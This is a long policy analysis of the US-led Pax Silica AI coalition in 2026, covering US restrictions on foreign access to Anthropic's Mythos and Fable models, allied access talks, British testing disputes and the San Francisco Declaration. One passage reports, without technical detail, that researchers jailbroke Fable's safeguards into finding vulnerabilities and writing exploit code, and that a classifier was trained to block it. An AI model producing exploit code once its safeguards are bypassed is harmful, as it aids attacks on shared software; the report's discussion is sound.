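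Supporters reply that joining showed the EU's intentions. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, called it "a powerful signal" that the most capable economies were choosing to work together. SEMI Europe sees the move, along with the trade agreement then nearing approval, as part of a gradual convergence between European and American supply-chain policy. Such a signal can affect investment, because a company may be more willing to build a mineral refinery in Europe if it expects European and American buyers to favour the same suppliers for years.

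The signature also gave the Commission a regular forum with American officials on AI supply chains, its first since the Trade and Technology Council lapsed. The Next Web reports that supporters hoped the EU could shape the rules from inside. That hope is hard to reconcile with Washington's reported refusal to negotiate in March. The EU had no say over the founding text, so its influence would depend on whether the group later wrote more detailed texts and whether EU member states could agree on what to ask for.

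The channel will probably be most useful on supply controls, where European governments have something the United States needs. It is less promising for discussing safety rules, even though the EU has more experience with them than any other member. EU member states' reservations were about autonomy, chips and the G7, and there is no report that any government made testing or incident reporting for frontier models a condition of joining.

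## The dispute over access to American frontier models, June to October 2026

While European governments were deciding whether to join Pax Silica, some of their officials were also seeking access to one American model, Anthropic's Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and that it could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. That skill can help attackers break in as well as help defenders repair flaws, so Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them check their own systems first.

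Foreign governments had to ask a private company for a tool they wanted for national security. India approached Anthropic and the US government in April, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). In May, 30 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Yossi Karadi, Israel's top cyberdefence official, said in Nextgov's *Iran's hackers are coordinating more closely, Israel's top cyberdefense official says* (2026) that he was also pressing the big AI companies. By early June, Anthropic had given access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers, according to a company statement in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Until then, the company had largely chosen the users itself.

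### The executive order of 2 June

Trump gave the US government a part in that choice with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. The order covers cyberattacks but not other dangers of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons. Published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), it gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

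Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The 30 days therefore come before any outside partner sees the model, and partners may see it well before the public does. The order does not define "trusted partner" or mention allied governments. The users it lists are federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

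Industry had already won a shorter review. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House was about to sign that draft when it abruptly postponed the event. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on one company.

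### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

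The department wanted to keep foreigners out, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, including Americans. It left its older models running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as an Indian engineer in California.

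The letter gave no details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that this standard would prevent any developer from releasing a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

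Anthropic's later tests support the objection. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but other researchers could check it by repeating the tests. If the result is right, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing. Officials still had some reason for caution on 12 June, because Fable was three days old and a method that exposed minor flaws might have exposed serious ones too.

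### How export law reached a chatbot

The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product, without first issuing a general rule. Exporters normally consult published rules to find out whether they need a licence. The department had used "is informed" letters to restrict some of Nvidia's chip sales to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

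Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns specific countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. A larger problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the export of a model's weights, but a person who types questions to Fable never receives the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

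Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, which probably gave the company most of what it wanted but did not settle whether the directive was lawful. That question matters to other countries because, if the department's reading of the law is correct, Commerce can cut off any foreign customer of an American AI service by writing to the supplier.

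### The partial approval and the lifting of the controls

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company says testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

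Meanwhile, the government also intervened with OpenAI, asking it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as a short-term step.

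On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, so it stayed out of use for a few more days. This distinction had some logic, because officials had vetted the users of Mythos but could not vet the general public.

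On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. He said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). According to DW, he wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

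Anthropic published its own commitments, which included giving the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would also report significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing and share its intelligence on attackers before publishing it. The commitments did not extend to foreign governments, although their citizens had also lost access.

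The company also changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the directive. The change could make another directive worse for allies, because a company that can check nationality could cut off only foreigners. In June, American customers lost the models too, which gave Washington a domestic reason to settle quickly.

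### The "trusted partners" idea at the G7

The shutdown came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met at Evian in France. On the first evening, several delegations discussed an exemption from the ban with American officials, mainly Lutnick. It would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies.

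If the partners were countries, their governments could have decided which banks or hospitals got the model. If they were companies, Washington would have kept that decision and could have given one French bank access while refusing another.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, argued for access on grounds of shared risk, saying that "our financial systems are interconnected" (The National, 2026). That is a good reason for Washington to want European banks to be secure, and Reuters reported that none of them yet had Mythos. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said he had appealed forcefully for access, according to Newsday. Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported on the last day of the summit that he expected progress within weeks.

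The leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI but did not adopt the scheme. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies". Lutnick used the term "trusted partners" in his letter nine days later, but Chatham House points out that all the organisations he approved were American. The general ban had ended by July, so foreign users needed an exemption only for Mythos.

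### ENISA's arrangement with Anthropic

The EU came closest to a working arrangement, which was with a company, Anthropic. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely, as Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported, and on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The latter is a reasonable worry, because using a company's model to search a system for flaws may show the company where they are.

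The June directive interrupted these talks. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after its release to selected partners, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The terms allow only defensive use, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. They do not cover the newer Mythos 5.1, so ENISA was already behind when it began testing. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it on 3 September.

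Washington was therefore only partly responsible for the delay. The directive lasted less than three weeks, but the talks took more than three months. The security terms and the remaining restrictions on Mythos 5, which only approved American organisations could use after 30 June, seem to have slowed the talks.

The EU also has legal powers that other partners lack. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Those powers became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. It has not said whether this influenced Anthropic. The powers do not apply to the US government, so if Commerce barred foreign access again, a developer could face an American order to withhold a model and a European order to hand it over.

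The Commission is working with ENISA on a plan for regular access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. The platform would remove one cause of delay, because officials would no longer have to argue over where and how they may use each new model.

### India's assurance and Israel's request

India took up the matter with the US government. S. Krishnan, the top official in India's IT ministry, met Helberg on the eve of the June Pax Silica summit. The next day he told reporters that the Americans had said "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

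This is a weak version of the promise that Indian analysts had wanted in February. Krishnan called it "an understanding" and, in South Asian Herald's version of his remarks, added, "I think that was an assurance." He did not mention a document. The promise covers only technology that India already has, so Washington could keep withholding Mythos without breaking it. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release.

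Krishnan spoke on 25 June, when Fable 5 was still unavailable in India after three days of access earlier that month. American officials probably meant the assurance to apply in the future, since otherwise Washington was already breaking it. India had a lot at stake. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company that runs computer systems for foreign clients, was to give Anthropic's models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

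Helberg said the US and Indian governments were discussing a secure and predictable framework for access to frontier models, according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*. Krishnan seemed unwilling to rely on such a framework alone, and said countries needed at least three or four trusted sources for each technology. Few countries can choose from that many suppliers of frontier models unless they include Chinese companies.

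Israel had a more urgent reason to want Mythos. Karadi said that Iranian hackers had become more organised and were sharing tools during the war with Iran, and he wanted the model to defend government networks. Israel does not appear to have announced an arrangement with either Anthropic or Washington since then. Anthropic did not publish a full list of early users, so Israeli organisations may have been among them. *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, treats the June directive as part of a trend and urges Israel to rethink its technological sovereignty. Israel had signed a bilateral AI statement with Washington five months before the directive, but the statement did not exempt Israeli citizens.

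### The dispute over testing in Britain

Britain had more experience with these models than any other ally. Its AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The companies gave the institute models voluntarily, and Britain's 2025 technology deal with Washington did not entitle Britain to them.

In September, Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Trump had met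 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, two days before Politico's report.

A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but it must have been recent, since the British had tested Fable before its release in June.

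The request fits the June executive order, which lets the government see a model before "other trusted partners" do. On that reading, Britain lost its place among the first to see new models but did not lose access altogether. But if the Americans use most of the time before a launch, British testers have less time to find a problem and the developer has less time to fix it.

The companies did not object to the request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). They had little reason to object, because the request cost them few sales and the June directive had shown what Washington could do to a company that displeased it.

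The administration reversed its position within about three weeks. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, interprets this as a softer American stance on international safety work. It adds that two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents. Neither the White House nor the companies had commented, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. Developers may now share models with Britain, but nothing requires them to, and the administration could repeat its request at any time.

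### Security against dependence

The American security argument is strongest for a model like Mythos 5, where a short American head start is easy to defend. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. HSF Kramer cites an AP report that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems. A government that learns this has good reason to want those systems repaired before more people can use the model. Each new user also gives spies another chance to gain access, even if the user works for a friendly government.

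The ban on Fable is harder to justify, because Fable had safeguards and weaker models could have done everything it did in the reported incident. Excluding allied testers also weakens security, since they might find flaws that the Americans miss, and much of the software that Mythos can attack is used on both sides of the Atlantic. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less of the evidence and trust they would need in a shared crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI.

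Allies worried more about depending on American models than about any one model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that users outside the United States can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government decides to cut them off. The paper doesn't object to tiers of access in themselves, but criticises the Americans for setting their threshold in secret, whereas the EU's powers to examine models are in a published law. A foreign hospital or bank can't plan around a rule it can't read, and has nobody to appeal to if officials exclude it.

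The June cut-off did limited harm because Fable had been released only three days earlier, had close substitutes, and was unavailable for less than three weeks. A later cut-off could do much more damage, because businesses will have built more of their work around these models. The US government's long quarrel with Anthropic made allies less confident about how the government would use its power. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Foreign customers could reasonably wonder whether security was the only reason they had lost access to Fable.

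Some are looking for alternatives to American models. RUSI reports that a group including the defence company BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Building a competitor to the leading American models would be expensive and slow. Open-weight models offer quicker protection against losing access because nobody can withdraw them, and many of the best are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

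Some of Trump's allies saw the same danger. In July, the government tightened its control over releases with a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, on the same day that Moonshot released Kimi K3. That model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." His warning fits the administration's argument for exporting American AI, that Chinese suppliers would meet any demand American companies did not.

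### Whether a written guarantee exists

No published text appears to guarantee any foreign government access to an American frontier model. The G7 did not adopt its proposed access scheme. The evidence of a commitment to India is an official's account of a conversation, and the evidence of one to Britain is a newspaper report. ENISA presumably has written terms with Anthropic, but the company cannot promise that the US government will let it honor them. The Pax Silica Declaration says only that members "will endeavor" to provide access to trusted partners.

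The United States may have privately promised foreign partners access. The White House completed its framework for reviewing models in early August and decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner. Even if the framework names foreign partners, they could not use the June order to enforce their place in it, because the order states that it creates no legal right for anyone against the United States.

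## The San Francisco Declaration and where each partner stands, August to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the State Department tried to demand more of its partners in Pax Silica. In August it had a draft letter telling them that they could not belong to both the US coalition and its Chinese rival. In November it asked them to sign a second declaration, on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. Israel and India signed, but the EU was not ready to.

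### The August letter

Reuters saw the draft letter and described it on 16 August in *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition if they sign*, published by The Jerusalem Post. The department had addressed it to the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity statement. In the draft, officials urged these governments to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The officials did not name China, but said that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

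The rival initiative was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping had launched in July. As far as Reuters knew, only Kazakhstan had joined both groups. The other partners, including India, therefore had no membership in the rival group to give up, though the letter would have discouraged them from joining.

Kazakhstan's embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters. The Chinese embassy said that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The State Department would not comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents, and Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter or whether it might still change the text. It remains unclear whether the department ever sent the letter.

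The letter would have added a condition that partners had not accepted. The Pax Silica Declaration does not forbid members from joining other groups, and at least ten of the 35 governments had never signed it. But the draft calls a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

Washington had some reason to want exclusive membership. According to Reuters, it hoped to deny China resources for building advanced AI, and Kazakhstan has minerals that both the US and China want. Members of a group that protects sensitive technology may also be reluctant to discuss weak points in front of a government that attends Beijing's meetings.

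But Kazakhstan borders China and trades heavily with it. If Washington forced it to choose sides, the United States could lose the minerals it wants. Many other countries also prefer not to choose. Zhang (2026), in *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势*, cites a September report by CSIS, the Washington think tank, which found that many middle-sized countries take part in several AI governance schemes without picking a side. Zhang writes for a Chinese state newspaper and chose a finding that suits Beijing, but the finding comes from an American institution.

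Siding with China would not necessarily make access to AI more secure. Reuters reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. A government that left the US coalition for fear of another cut-off like the one in June could face the same problem with a Chinese supplier, unless it relied on published open-weight models.

### Who signed in San Francisco

Helberg gathered partners in San Francisco on 15 November for what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. There they signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to the department's release, as Targeted News Service reproduced it, "the United States and nine Pax Silica participants" signed.

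Some reports seem to give only eight partners. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), for example, counts India separately from the eight, so its total is also ten. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) names the same ten governments as the State Department photo caption in Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*:

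- the United States
- Australia
- Britain
- India
- Israel
- Japan
- Qatar
- Singapore
- South Korea
- the United Arab Emirates

These are the seven founders of Pax Silica plus Qatar and the UAE, which signed the founding declaration in January 2026, and India, which signed it in February. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories to that declaration by August, so most members have not signed the new text. Kazakhstan's absence is weak evidence that Washington had begun to exclude it, because no other government that joined after February signed on the day either.

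### What the signatories agreed to protect

The founding declaration mentioned sensitive technology without defining it. The San Francisco Declaration defines two categories of assets that the signatories intend to protect, which Times of Oman describes in detail:

- **Sensitive technologies** are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities essential to the AI supply chain. They qualify if theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could bring a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage, or endanger national or economic security.
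- **Critical infrastructure** is the physical and digital systems that support the supply chain and essential services, such as ports, transport, energy networks, communications and logistics platforms. The test is whether disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data passing through them could seriously harm a country's economy or essential services.

The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets from "undue access, influence or control". They want more diverse suppliers and say it is important to address economic coercion and practices that distort competition. They affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

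The first definition is broad enough to cover a frontier model's weights and the methods a company used to train it. Including the weights could matter for access controls, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But published accounts of the text do not mention model weights, and the signatories may have been thinking mainly of chips.

Protecting know-how is one of the initiative's main aims, according to Israel National News. It is harder than controlling machines, because an engineer can take a manufacturing method to a new employer without carrying anything that customs could stop. A foreign company can also buy a small firm for its engineers, or learn from it through a research partnership. Governments therefore need rules on trade secrets and foreign investment as well as export licences.

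A promise to enforce national policies more strongly does little in a country that does not yet have the relevant law, and the signatories differ in how far they have developed laws against technology leaks. South Korea has prosecuted former Samsung employees for taking memory-chip technology to a Chinese competitor. In 2025, Israel was still working on a law against leaks of technology to China.

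Including infrastructure broadens Pax Silica's scope. Helberg told the Financial Times that the technology to design a chip, the machine to make it and the port that ships it might all be in different countries. In his view, the declaration matters because participants agreed to treat their security as a shared responsibility. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports his remarks. His reasoning could lead to pressure on Israel over the Haifa terminal that a Chinese state-owned company operates, although the signatories did not say who counts as hostile.

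### No immediate trade restrictions

The declaration is a political text. Radar Digital explains that it creates no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and that specific measures depend on later decisions by the participants. Guancha adds that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on joint export controls against China.

The lack of a list is a serious gap because export officials normally check a product against entries with technical thresholds, such as a chip's processing speed. The San Francisco definitions have no such thresholds, so officials in Tokyo could treat equipment as sensitive while officials in Abu Dhabi let the same equipment through. An exporter could then route the sale through the country with looser controls. For now, the members share only general definitions, although the State Department said the declaration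 gives the coalition "a common baseline".

The declaration does not name China, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), but Beijing took it as a move against China. On 16 November, a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines or forming closed circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten governments of politicising the supply chain.

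Zhang's two more practical criticisms are that buying only from allies usually costs more, and that American export controls have helped Chinese chip companies grow while weakening Nvidia's position in China. Both points have merit, but partners have their own reasons to pay for alternatives, since China has used its control over minerals such as gallium to decide who gets them. A second supplier can be worth a higher price even if partners intend to keep buying from China.

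### The five working groups

The signatories proposed five working groups to turn the declaration into practical cooperation. They would cover:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important parts of the economy
- cooperation on each layer of the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI technology

The group on security and resilience would be best suited to draft the missing list of controlled technologies. It could also share warnings about attempted thefts or compare how members protect data centres. The group on safe harbours seems to cover protected industrial sites, which Bureaucracy Times calls "secure industrial hubs". The parks Washington has planned in Israel and the Philippines would be obvious candidates.

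The group on innovation policy could weaken safety rules as well as strengthen them. American officials could use it to argue that mandatory testing or incident reporting slows companies down. A government that favours such rules could defend them in the same meetings, but none of the ten signatories has a law as extensive as the EU's AI Act.

No group's stated subject is model testing or AI incident reporting. "Security" here seems to mean protection against theft, sabotage and foreign control, rather than checking whether a model is dangerous. The members have relevant expertise, since six of the ten (the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes. They could have given Pax Silica a role in testing but have kept that work separate.

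It is also unclear how much money the initiative has. In March, the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. The $250 million would cover only a small fraction of the cost of an advanced chip factory. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

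A cargo-checking project in Panama has similar problems. In August, the State Department opened a competition for the project, called the Silicon Highway, which appears to be a version of the Pax Pass platform announced at the June summit. Applicants had eight days to respond. The department had proposed spending up to $50 million, but the public listing put the estimated total funding at zero. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract or started work.

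The Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a State Department strategy covering Pax Silica, but the request appears in an explanatory statement and may never become law.

### The idea of collaborative sovereignty

Israel presented the declaration as an example of "Collaborative Sovereignty", which Israel National News describes as countries working together to protect their technological abilities while depending less on outside suppliers. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, said that "true technological sovereignty is not built in isolation" and that it requires deep alliances.

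The idea makes economic sense because no signatory, including Israel, could build a full AI supply chain by itself. If Japan supplies chipmaking materials, South Korea supplies memory and Israel designs networking equipment, each gets more than it could afford alone. Askal also wants Israel to contribute its experience in defence and cybersecurity, and expects it to have a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure.

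But under this idea, other members are insiders, which leaves out the possibility that one of them will cut off the rest. The US government did that in June, when its order to Anthropic barred Israelis, Indians and Britons from the company's newest models. The San Francisco signatories stressed "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but did not promise to warn each other before restricting access or to compensate anyone who loses it.

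Dependence is less worrying when it is mutual. Washington would hesitate to cut off South Korea because American AI companies need Korean memory chips. It would risk less by cutting off a country that mostly buys finished technology. "Collaborative sovereignty" therefore describes the position of Japan or South Korea better than India's, with Israel somewhere in between.

### Why European governments objected

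The Europeans raised their concerns before the San Francisco meeting. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. It listed three problems for EU countries: vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. France had led the resistance to the founding declaration in the spring, but it is unclear which governments objected this time.

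Some governments considered the terms "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" too broad and wanted more objective criteria, according to Guancha's account of the Euronews report. They worried that Washington could define the terms itself and then press allies to impose new restrictions.

The definitions leave room for that. A German factory robot could count as a manufacturing capability essential to the AI supply chain. A dispute over ports is also easy to imagine. The Chinese state-owned company COSCO bought control of Piraeus, Greece's largest port, in 2016, and American officials could argue that this is the kind of "hostile control" the signatories want to prevent.

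Defenders of the text could correctly reply that its vagueness gives the Europeans some legal protection, because the declaration is not binding and the EU can apply its own interpretation of any term that is not precisely defined. In practice, though, the United States has more ways to punish a partner that disagrees with its reading, including tariffs and limits on chip exports, so clear criteria would mostly help the weaker side.

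The argument over "superintelligence" was partly about the word itself, which the Trump administration shortens to SI and uses for AI in general, not only for AI far beyond human ability. The Commission asked for a note explaining that the EU understood the term to mean "artificial intelligence". The AI Act sets out duties for AI systems and general-purpose models but has no separate category for superintelligence, so using the term in an international text could cause confusion about which rules apply.

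The meaning of "SI" also mattered politically. As the term is usually used, a government that signed a pledge to protect "SI supply chains" would seem to endorse building machines much more capable than people, which some politicians and researchers want to ban.

The EU largely got what it wanted on this point. Guancha reports that the final text has a footnote under which "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence for some participants. Those governments can therefore sign without endorsing a race to superintelligence in the usual sense, though the others may mean something more ambitious. The disagreement has little effect on supply controls, because artificial intelligence and superintelligence need the same chips and power stations. It would matter a great deal if Pax Silica ever discussed limits on superintelligence, because the members would first have to agree on what the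 word means.

The concern about regulatory autonomy is harder to settle with a footnote. The working group on innovation policy would give American officials a regular forum to press for lighter rules. The group could not change the AI Act, but the Commission might still end up explaining each enforcement decision to members who mostly regulate less.

Chinese commentators had raised a similar worry in June, when the EU signed the founding declaration. Ding Chun of Fudan University warned that Europe could face US restrictions that apply beyond US borders and pressure to buy more American technology (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). Ding's warning suits China's interests, but American officials have openly threatened to apply US export law to goods made abroad.

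### Whether the Europeans have since signed

The Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden do not appear to have signed the San Francisco Declaration by early December. All four had joined Pax Silica by June, and the Financial Times reported on 16 November that it expected them to sign the new text that week. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily still described the declaration as an agreement between the United States and nine partners, and no report of a European signature seems to have followed. The Commission announced in June that it had signed the founding declaration, so its silence now is fairly good evidence that it has not signed this one.

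The Commission's delay was partly procedural. Member states authorised the Commission on 11 November to negotiate with the United States, but did not finish their internal discussions in time for it to sign on 15 November, according to Guancha. The estimate of another week was optimistic, since the Council had taken more than two months to settle the mandate for the founding declaration.

The delay also suggests that one of the June safeguards had some value. The Commission had promised to seek the Council's guidance on any change to the initiative. A pact covering ports, energy and communications was clearly such a change, and governments with doubts had a chance to raise them before anyone signed for the EU.

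It is less obvious why Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden waited. All three had signed the founding declaration in their own names and did not need the Commission's permission. They may have wanted to sign with the Commission to avoid repeating the spring's divisions, or to see what further changes it could get.

If the EU waits, the ten signatories can set up the working groups without it. If those groups write detailed definitions, the Europeans may again have to accept or reject a text that others drafted. They still have some leverage, because a plan to protect chipmaking technology is incomplete without the Netherlands, the home of ASML.

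### Where each partner stands in early December 2026

Besides the common texts, the United States has an AI Acceleration Partnership with the UAE. Helberg said in June that "current events" had made its work more meaningful, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

The table covers agreements with the United States and lists the AI Opportunity statement only where a signature is confirmed. None of these texts contains a binding safety rule or a limit on use, and none guarantees access to American models. They control only supply, though the San Francisco Declaration could extend to model weights.

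| Partner | Texts signed | Legal force | Controls they contain | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Trade framework (August 2025); Pax Silica Declaration (June 2026) | Non-binding | Supply: a plan to match US technology security rules | Signing the San Francisco Declaration; confirmation of access to advanced chips |
| Israel | Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025); AI statement and technology park memorandum (January 2026); San Francisco Declaration | Statements non-binding; force of the memorandum unclear | Supply: protection of technology and know-how | Site and terms of the park; access to Mythos |
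| India | TRUST statement (February 2025); trade framework, Pax Silica Declaration and AI statement (February 2026); AI Opportunity statement (June 2026); San Francisco Declaration | Non-binding | Supply: cooperation on export controls | A framework for access to frontier models |
| Britain | Technology Prosperity Deal (September 2025, suspended that December); Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025); San Francisco Declaration | Non-binding | Supply: enforcement of its own rules | A lasting basis for testing American models before release |
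| Japan | Technology Prosperity Deal (October 2025); Pax Silica Declaration and bilateral statement (December 2025); AI Opportunity statement (June 2026); San Francisco Declaration | Non-binding | Supply: enforcement of its own rules | How far to match US limits on chipmaking machines |
| South Korea | Technology Prosperity Deal (October 2025); Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025); San Francisco Declaration | Non-binding | Supply: stronger export controls and enforcement | Easing rules on where companies store data |
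| UAE | AI Acceleration Partnership (2025); Pax Silica Declaration (January 2026); AI Opportunity statement (June 2026); San Francisco Declaration | Political texts non-binding; US chip licences enforceable | Supply: security rules aligned with US ones; licence conditions on chips | Further chip licences; G42's proposal for tracking chips |
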